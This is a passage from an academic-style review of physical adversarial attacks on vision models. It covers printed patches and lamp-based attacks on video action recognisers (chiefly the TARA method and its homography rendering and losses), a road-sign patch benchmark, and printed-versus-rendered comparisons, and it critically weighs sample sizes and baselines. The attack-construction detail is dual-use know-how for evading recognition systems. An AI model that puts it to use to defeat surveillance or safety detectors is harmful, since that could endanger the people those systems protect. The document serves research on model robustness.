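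Most other work with light has targeted systems other than video action recognisers. Researchers have used a flickering bulb to disrupt neural video compression, which could also affect a recogniser that reads the decompressed video. *VIPA* (2026) projects patterns that fool image classifiers from several viewpoints. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) tests physical light on models that combine images and text, and notes that earlier light attacks mostly targeted convolutional networks for tasks such as traffic-sign recognition. *Across Viewpoints and Time*, by Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), tests a filmed attack on newer video models, but it uses a printed texture and does not compare it with flickering light.

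## Printed patches in filmed actions

A printed patch takes up a small part of the frame, and its position, size and shape change whenever the camera or the object carrying it moves. To fool an action recogniser, one fixed pattern has to keep working as these changes occur throughout a clip. A lamp, by contrast, tints everything the camera films, so an attacker doesn't have to aim it.

### A patch that follows its subject

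An attacker who edits a video file can compute a different perturbation for every frame. In *A motional but temporally consistent physical video examples*, Du, Wei and colleagues (2022) argue that a physical perturbation must move with the scene while its pattern stays the same. Their method tracks the subject through the video and uses the centre of the tracked region to plot the patch's path. A step they call gradient sharing then produces a single pattern, presumably by combining the changes that would strengthen the attack in each frame.

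Du and colleagues report a success rate of 77.5% against a system that recognises actions in real time. The abstract does not name the model or the actions, or explain how the patch got into the scene. Someone could have worn it, held it up or shown it on a screen. The abstract also omits the number of trials. A rate of 77.5% requires at least 40 trials (31 successes), and with only 40 the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Without these details, and without a figure for an ordinary patch of the same size, the 77.5% is hard to compare with the rates for clothing or for the lamp.

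Du and colleagues, who used a patch, and Pony and colleagues, who used a lamp, both claim to be the first to attack action recognition in the physical world. Pony and colleagues have the stronger claim because their work appeared at CVPR in 2021, while the patch paper appeared in a journal in September 2022. Du and colleagues may well have made the first patch that misled an action recogniser outside a video file.

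### Drawing a patch onto a moving surface

Xia and colleagues describe their tests in much more detail. Their attack, TARA, looks for one patch that an attacker could print, stick to a flat object and leave there. The attacker has white-box access to the model but can't control how the object or the camera then moves.

The attack targets two main tasks. In recognition, the model classifies the action in a clip from Something-Something V2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects. In anticipation, the model predicts the next action from part of an EPIC-KITCHENS-100 clip. People filmed these clips in their kitchens with head-mounted cameras. All the models take video frames as input rather than joint positions.

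While computing the patch, software draws it into each frame:

x̃ₜ = (1 − Mₜ) · xₜ + Mₜ · W(δ, Hₜ)

Here xₜ is the original frame at time t, δ is the patch and x̃ₜ is the frame the model receives. W uses Hₜ to redraw the patch as it would appear from the camera's position. The mask Mₜ is 1 where the patch is visible and 0 where it is not, and may be in between at the edges. If the original pixel is 100, the patch's pixel is 200 and the mask is 0.5, the result is 150. Where a hand passes in front of the patch, the mask is 0, so the hand stays in the picture.

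Hₜ is a homography, the rule that relates points on a flat surface to points in an image of it. It sends a point (u, v) on the patch to a horizontal position

x = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + 1)

and to a vertical position given by a similar formula with the same denominator. The division produces perspective. Take an invented patch 100 units wide, with x = u / (1 + 0.005u). Its left edge stays at 0, its middle lands at 40 and its right edge at about 67. The left half is therefore 40 pixels wide and the right half only 27, as they would be if the right side were farther from the camera. Stretching and rotation alone would keep the halves equal.

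To find Hₜ, a person first marks a suitable flat region in one frame. Software places a grid of points on it, tracks them through the clip and fits a homography to their movements, discarding points whose movements are inconsistent with the rest. Other models outline hands and objects that pass in front of the region. People then check the results for drift and wrong outlines. Xia and colleagues prepared 605 kitchen clips and 328 Something-Something clips this way. In the kitchen clips, the patch covers about 2% of the image on average.

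The equation moves and hides the patch but does not adjust its brightness to match the lighting in the scene. A white area of the pattern stays just as white in a dark corner of the kitchen, which probably makes the drawn patch stand out more than a printed one would.

### Alignment and refinement

A single patch has to work across many clips, but a change that strengthens it in one clip often weakens it in another. Suppose that brightening one pixel of the patch by one level would raise the model's error by 3 units in a clip of someone opening a drawer but lower it by 2 in a clip of someone rinsing a plate. Averaged over the two clips, the error would rise by only 0.5. Xia and colleagues found that gradients from different clips conflicted substantially in this way, and that an update computed on one clip brought little benefit in others.

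TARA therefore starts by making the clips look alike to the model. Inside the network, each clip is represented by a long list of numbers. Let aᵢ be this representation for clip i with the patch, and cᵢ the one without it. The first stage minimises the average, over all pairs of different clips i and j, of

log(1 + exp([s(aᵢ, cᵢ) − s(aᵢ, aⱼ)] / τ))

where s measures the similarity of two representations, with 1 as the maximum, and τ is 0.1. The term shrinks when a patched clip resembles other patched clips more than it resembles its own clean version. If the two similarities are 0.9 to the clean version and 0.3 to another patched clip, the term is about 6. If the patch changes them to 0.4 and 0.7, it falls to about 0.05.

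This stage doesn't use the correct labels at all. It pushes every clip towards the same region of the model's internal space, where changes to the patch are more likely to have the same effect on all of them. The second stage then lowers the probability of the correct action in each clip. It gives more weight to clips in which less of the patch is visible, using

w = √(median visible area / visible area in this clip)

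with a minimum of 0.5 and a maximum of 2, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. A clip that shows a quarter of the median area gets a weight of 2. One that shows a sixteenth would get 4 without the cap. The weighting stops clips with a large, clear view of the patch from dominating the result.

### What the digital tests compare

In the first tests, Xia and colleagues drew the patch digitally onto held-out clips. They counted an attack as successful if it made the model wrong on a clip it had right before. They also drew plain black patches and random patches of the same kind, which show how many errors come from putting any object in the scene. The table gives success rates on the held-out kitchen clips.

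| Patch | V-JEPA2-L | V-JEPA2.1-B | AVT-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Random | 4.7% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| TARA, with the patch fixed at the image centre during optimisation | 10.9% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| EOT, using the tracked movements | 25.1% | 57.1% | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| TARA without alignment | 22.7% | 58.3% | 28.3% | 36.4% |
| TARA without refinement | 22.7% | 65.0% | 30.0% | 39.2% |
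| TARA | 26.1% | 67.1% | 30.0% | 41.1% |

V-JEPA2-L and V-JEPA2.1-B are recent models pretrained to predict hidden parts of videos, and AVT-B is an older transformer built for anticipation. The controls rarely caused errors, so nearly all of TARA's success comes from the optimised pattern. The effect of optimisation is clearer here than for the flickering lamp, where random colours also caused many errors.

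On Something-Something, the average failure rates were lower, at 26.0% for TARA, 6.4% for a black patch and 2.3% for a random one. The gap between TARA and the black patch was narrower for one model, VideoMAE-B, which failed 17.7% of the time with TARA and 10.8% with the black patch. Covering part of the scene may therefore explain more than half of TARA's effect on that model.

Leaving out the tracked movements causes the largest drop in the table. When Xia and colleagues computed the patch at a fixed place in the middle of the image, its average success on held-out kitchen clips fell from 41.1% to 6.6%, barely better than a random pattern. V-JEPA2.1-B accounts for much of this fall. Success against V-JEPA2-L, the model used in the later printed test, fell less, from 26.1% to 10.9%.

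A patch that never moves during optimisation is also a very weak baseline. It lacks changes in position, size, perspective and occlusion, and the ablation cannot separate their effects. An attacker without tracked footage could still place the patch at random positions, sizes and angles, as ordinary EOT does. The version of EOT in the table used the same tracked movements as TARA, so there is no result for EOT with random movements. The results show that a patch must be optimised for movement, but not whether it needs recorded movements.

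A separate test on V-JEPA2-L gives better evidence about movement. Xia and colleagues paired familiar and unfamiliar footage with familiar and unfamiliar patch paths, using 74 clips for each of the four combinations.

| Footage | Familiar movement | Unfamiliar movement |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40.5% | 31.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 43.2% | 28.8% |

New footage changed success by less than 3 points in either direction. New movement reduced it by 9 points on familiar footage and 14 on unfamiliar footage. The 74 unfamiliar clips come from only 35 recordings, so the effective sample is smaller than 74.

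TARA's advantage over EOT is also uncertain on this model. On the held-out kitchen clips, every percentage for V-JEPA2-L matches a whole number of clips out of 211, which would mean TARA succeeded on 55 and EOT on 53. When Xia and colleagues repeated TARA with different random starting points, one run succeeded on about 52. The gap is wider on V-JEPA2.1-B, at ten points. It is also wider with unfamiliar footage and movement, where EOT's success rate was only 16.2%.

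### The same patch on paper

For the physical test, Xia and colleagues stuck printed patches to roughly flat surfaces and filmed people performing actions nearby. For each sample, they made separate recordings with a clean surface, the printed pattern, and a plain white patch of the same size in the same place. The white patch is easy to track, so they used its recording to get the homographies and masks for drawing any other pattern onto the footage. They also compared the printed pattern with the white patch, which helped exclude errors that any piece of paper would cause.

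They printed patches only for V-JEPA2-L. The table compares them with digital projections onto the new recordings.

| Task | Patch | Digital projection | Print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | TARA | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| Anticipation | EOT | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Recognition | TARA | 25.8% | 28.2% |
| Recognition | EOT | 21.2% | 23.1% |

No pair of results differs by more than 2.4 points, and in recognition the printed patches did slightly better than the projected ones. If this is right, printing and filming barely weakened the attack once the patch was adapted to movement. That would contrast sharply with Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, which worked less often in print than in digital tests.

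The sample is probably too small to establish it. Xia and colleagues do not say how many printed clips the rates represent, but the smallest numbers that fit are 28 for anticipation and 39 for recognition. In that case, TARA would have succeeded on 9 of the anticipation clips and EOT on 8. In recognition, TARA would have succeeded on 11 and EOT on 9. The projected rates fit 74 anticipation clips and 85 recognition clips, so the printed and projected results do not appear to cover the same set. If the 28 printed and 74 projected clips are all treated as independent, the true difference between print and projection in anticipation could be about 20 points in either direction. Twice as many printed clips would also fit the percentages, but the uncertainty would still be large.

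The comparison may also favour the prints. A digital projection changes only the pattern in the clip, but a print requires another performance, and the model may fail on it because the person moved differently. If this alone caused errors in one repeat out of ten, it would account for about 3 of the 28 printed clips, a third of TARA's successes. Filming the white patch twice and counting new errors in the second recording would measure this effect, but Xia and colleagues report no such test.

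The other difference is how long the pattern is visible. The software draws nothing when tracking fails, and it had a usable projection in about 81% of the sampled frames from the new recordings. In some of the remaining frames the patch was hidden or out of view, but in others a printed patch may have been visible while the projection was missing. This advantage for the printed patch could easily mask a small loss of effectiveness from printing.

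Xia and colleagues also simulated several kinds of camera and printing damage separately. Success stayed fairly stable under changes in brightness, added noise and JPEG compression, but fell with stronger blur, particularly in anticipation. A poor print, an out-of-focus lens or quick movement might cause blur, so the near-equal results in the printed test may depend on sharp footage. Neither stage of TARA includes a term that favours smooth patterns, which might help against blur while somewhat reducing digital success.

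For V-JEPA2-L, failing to prepare the patch for movement seems to have weakened the attack more than printing did. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger than the evidence that printing had almost no effect. The attack also requires the model's parameters, which an attacker might have if the system used a public model unchanged, but probably not otherwise. Xia and colleagues give results only for patches computed on the model under attack. They did not test printed patches on V-JEPA2.1-B, which was far more vulnerable in the digital tests.

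### Road signs in real photographs

Xia and colleagues' results are more favourable to the attacker than those of the largest earlier test of realistic patches. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) drew patches onto 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world. They attacked sign detectors, and an attack succeeded if the detector missed a sign or misclassified it.

For each sign, software finds the shape in the photograph and works out how a patch on its surface would appear. It also adjusts the patch's colours with

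P′ = αP + β

where P is a pixel of the patch on a scale from 0 to 1, β is the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. For a sign in the shade with percentiles of 0.1 and 0.5, β is 0.1 and α is 0.4. White in the pattern then becomes 0.5 and black becomes 0.1, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast.

To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs with and without a patch in four scenes and lighting conditions. They compared the real patches in these 44 pairs of photographs with rendered ones. The rendered corners were off by about 1.1 on average, compared with 1.7 when they only moved and resized the patch. Colour values were off by about 0.11. These results support the realism of the images, although a rendered patch can look right and still affect a detector differently from a real one.

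The study compared its results with a common, simpler test that pastes a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds and rotates it slightly. The table shows success rates on the version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign. The small patch was 10 by 10 inches, and the large one was two rectangles, each 10 by 20 inches.

| Detector | Small, simple test | Small, realistic test | Large, simple test | Large, realistic test |
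|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overestimated success every time, by up to 50 points for the small patch. It also poorly predicted which types of sign were easiest to attack. Adversarial training reduced the small patch's success rate in the realistic test to between 0.1% and 12.7%.

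Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had believed, and report that a clearly visible patch succeeds less than 28% of the time. That figure is roughly in line with the fuller version of the benchmark, which has 100 types of sign and in which the small patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 points. But 28% is too low for the results in the table, and the large patch defeated every undefended detector more than 80% of the time. The realistic test is strong evidence against trusting simple simulations, but weaker evidence for dismissing patches in general.

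Leaving out the change in lighting raised attack success by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, a larger effect than simplifying the geometry. Geometry mattered most in TARA, but the two studies simplified it differently. Hingun and colleagues compared good perspective with simpler ways of fitting a patch to the right place on the sign, whereas the weakened version of TARA never moved the patch at all. Movement across the frame could therefore matter more than lighting, and lighting more than small errors of perspective. Xia and colleagues' projection leaves out lighting, so their results cannot show how much it matters relative to geometry.

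### Later replies

*AdvReal*, the study of printed clothing, repeats the warning from Hingun and colleagues and criticizes earlier attacks for ignoring realistic conditions. Its clothes, designed with simulated lighting and folds, did better when printed. But poor preparation does not fully explain the low rates on road signs. Hingun and colleagues computed their patches with the same realistic rendering they used in the test, and adding random colour changes and noise hardly affected the results. However, they used only 5 or 50 photographs for each type of sign, and say an attacker might benefit from more.

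Xia and colleagues address a different limitation, which is that still photographs cannot show how a patch's appearance changes from one moment to the next. Others could use their tracked clips and matched recordings to test new patches along the same paths.

Even with matched recordings, an average can hide large errors. *AdvScene* compares printed patches with software-drawn ones from the same camera positions in seven scenes, with about 305 images per scene. The target was an image classifier and the objects included road signs, a book and a laptop. Some of the results were:

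| Distance | Angle from straight ahead | Printed | Drawn by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| All images | All angles | 45.3% | 51.7% |

The overall success rates differ by only 6 points because the drawn patch does better than the print from some positions and worse from others. Close up and at a steep angle, the drawn patch worked in 60% of images, while the print almost never worked. The print did very well at the same steep angles from slightly farther away, so angle alone can't explain the failure. The objects photographed from each position may have mattered.

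TARA's projections follow a tracked surface and may reproduce steep views better than this baseline did. But Xia and colleagues do not break down their printed results by distance or angle, so the match between 32.4% and 32.1% could come from similar behaviour at every distance and angle, or from errors that cancel out.

*AdvScene* also reports that preparing a patch for changes of viewpoint widened the range of positions in which it worked, while terms for printability and smoothness made less difference. This seems to agree with TARA's result, but *AdvScene* compared these terms in rendered scenes, where a printability term has little chance to help because the patch is never printed.

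### From a flat object to a person

A homography is exact only for a flat surface. TARA's patches sat on objects that barely bent, so four marked corners were enough to describe how the pattern would look. A patch on someone's chest folds as they reach forward and disappears from view when they turn around, so TARA's small loss gives little reason to expect an equally small loss for patches on clothing.

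The kitchen videos also differ from surveillance or fall-alarm footage because the camera is on the person's head, so usually only their hands are visible. The surroundings take up much of the frame, and an object near the hands may be one of the best clues to what happens next. Footage of a whole body from across a room gives a recogniser other clues, and the same patch would cover far fewer pixels.

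The results also do not carry over to recognisers that take only joints as input, because the attack is not designed to disturb a pose estimator. A pose estimator might still sometimes mistake a patch on a worktop for a wrist, particularly when the patch lies close to the real one. Researchers could test this by running a pose estimator on Xia and colleagues' recordings and comparing the hand positions beside the printed pattern with those beside the white patch.
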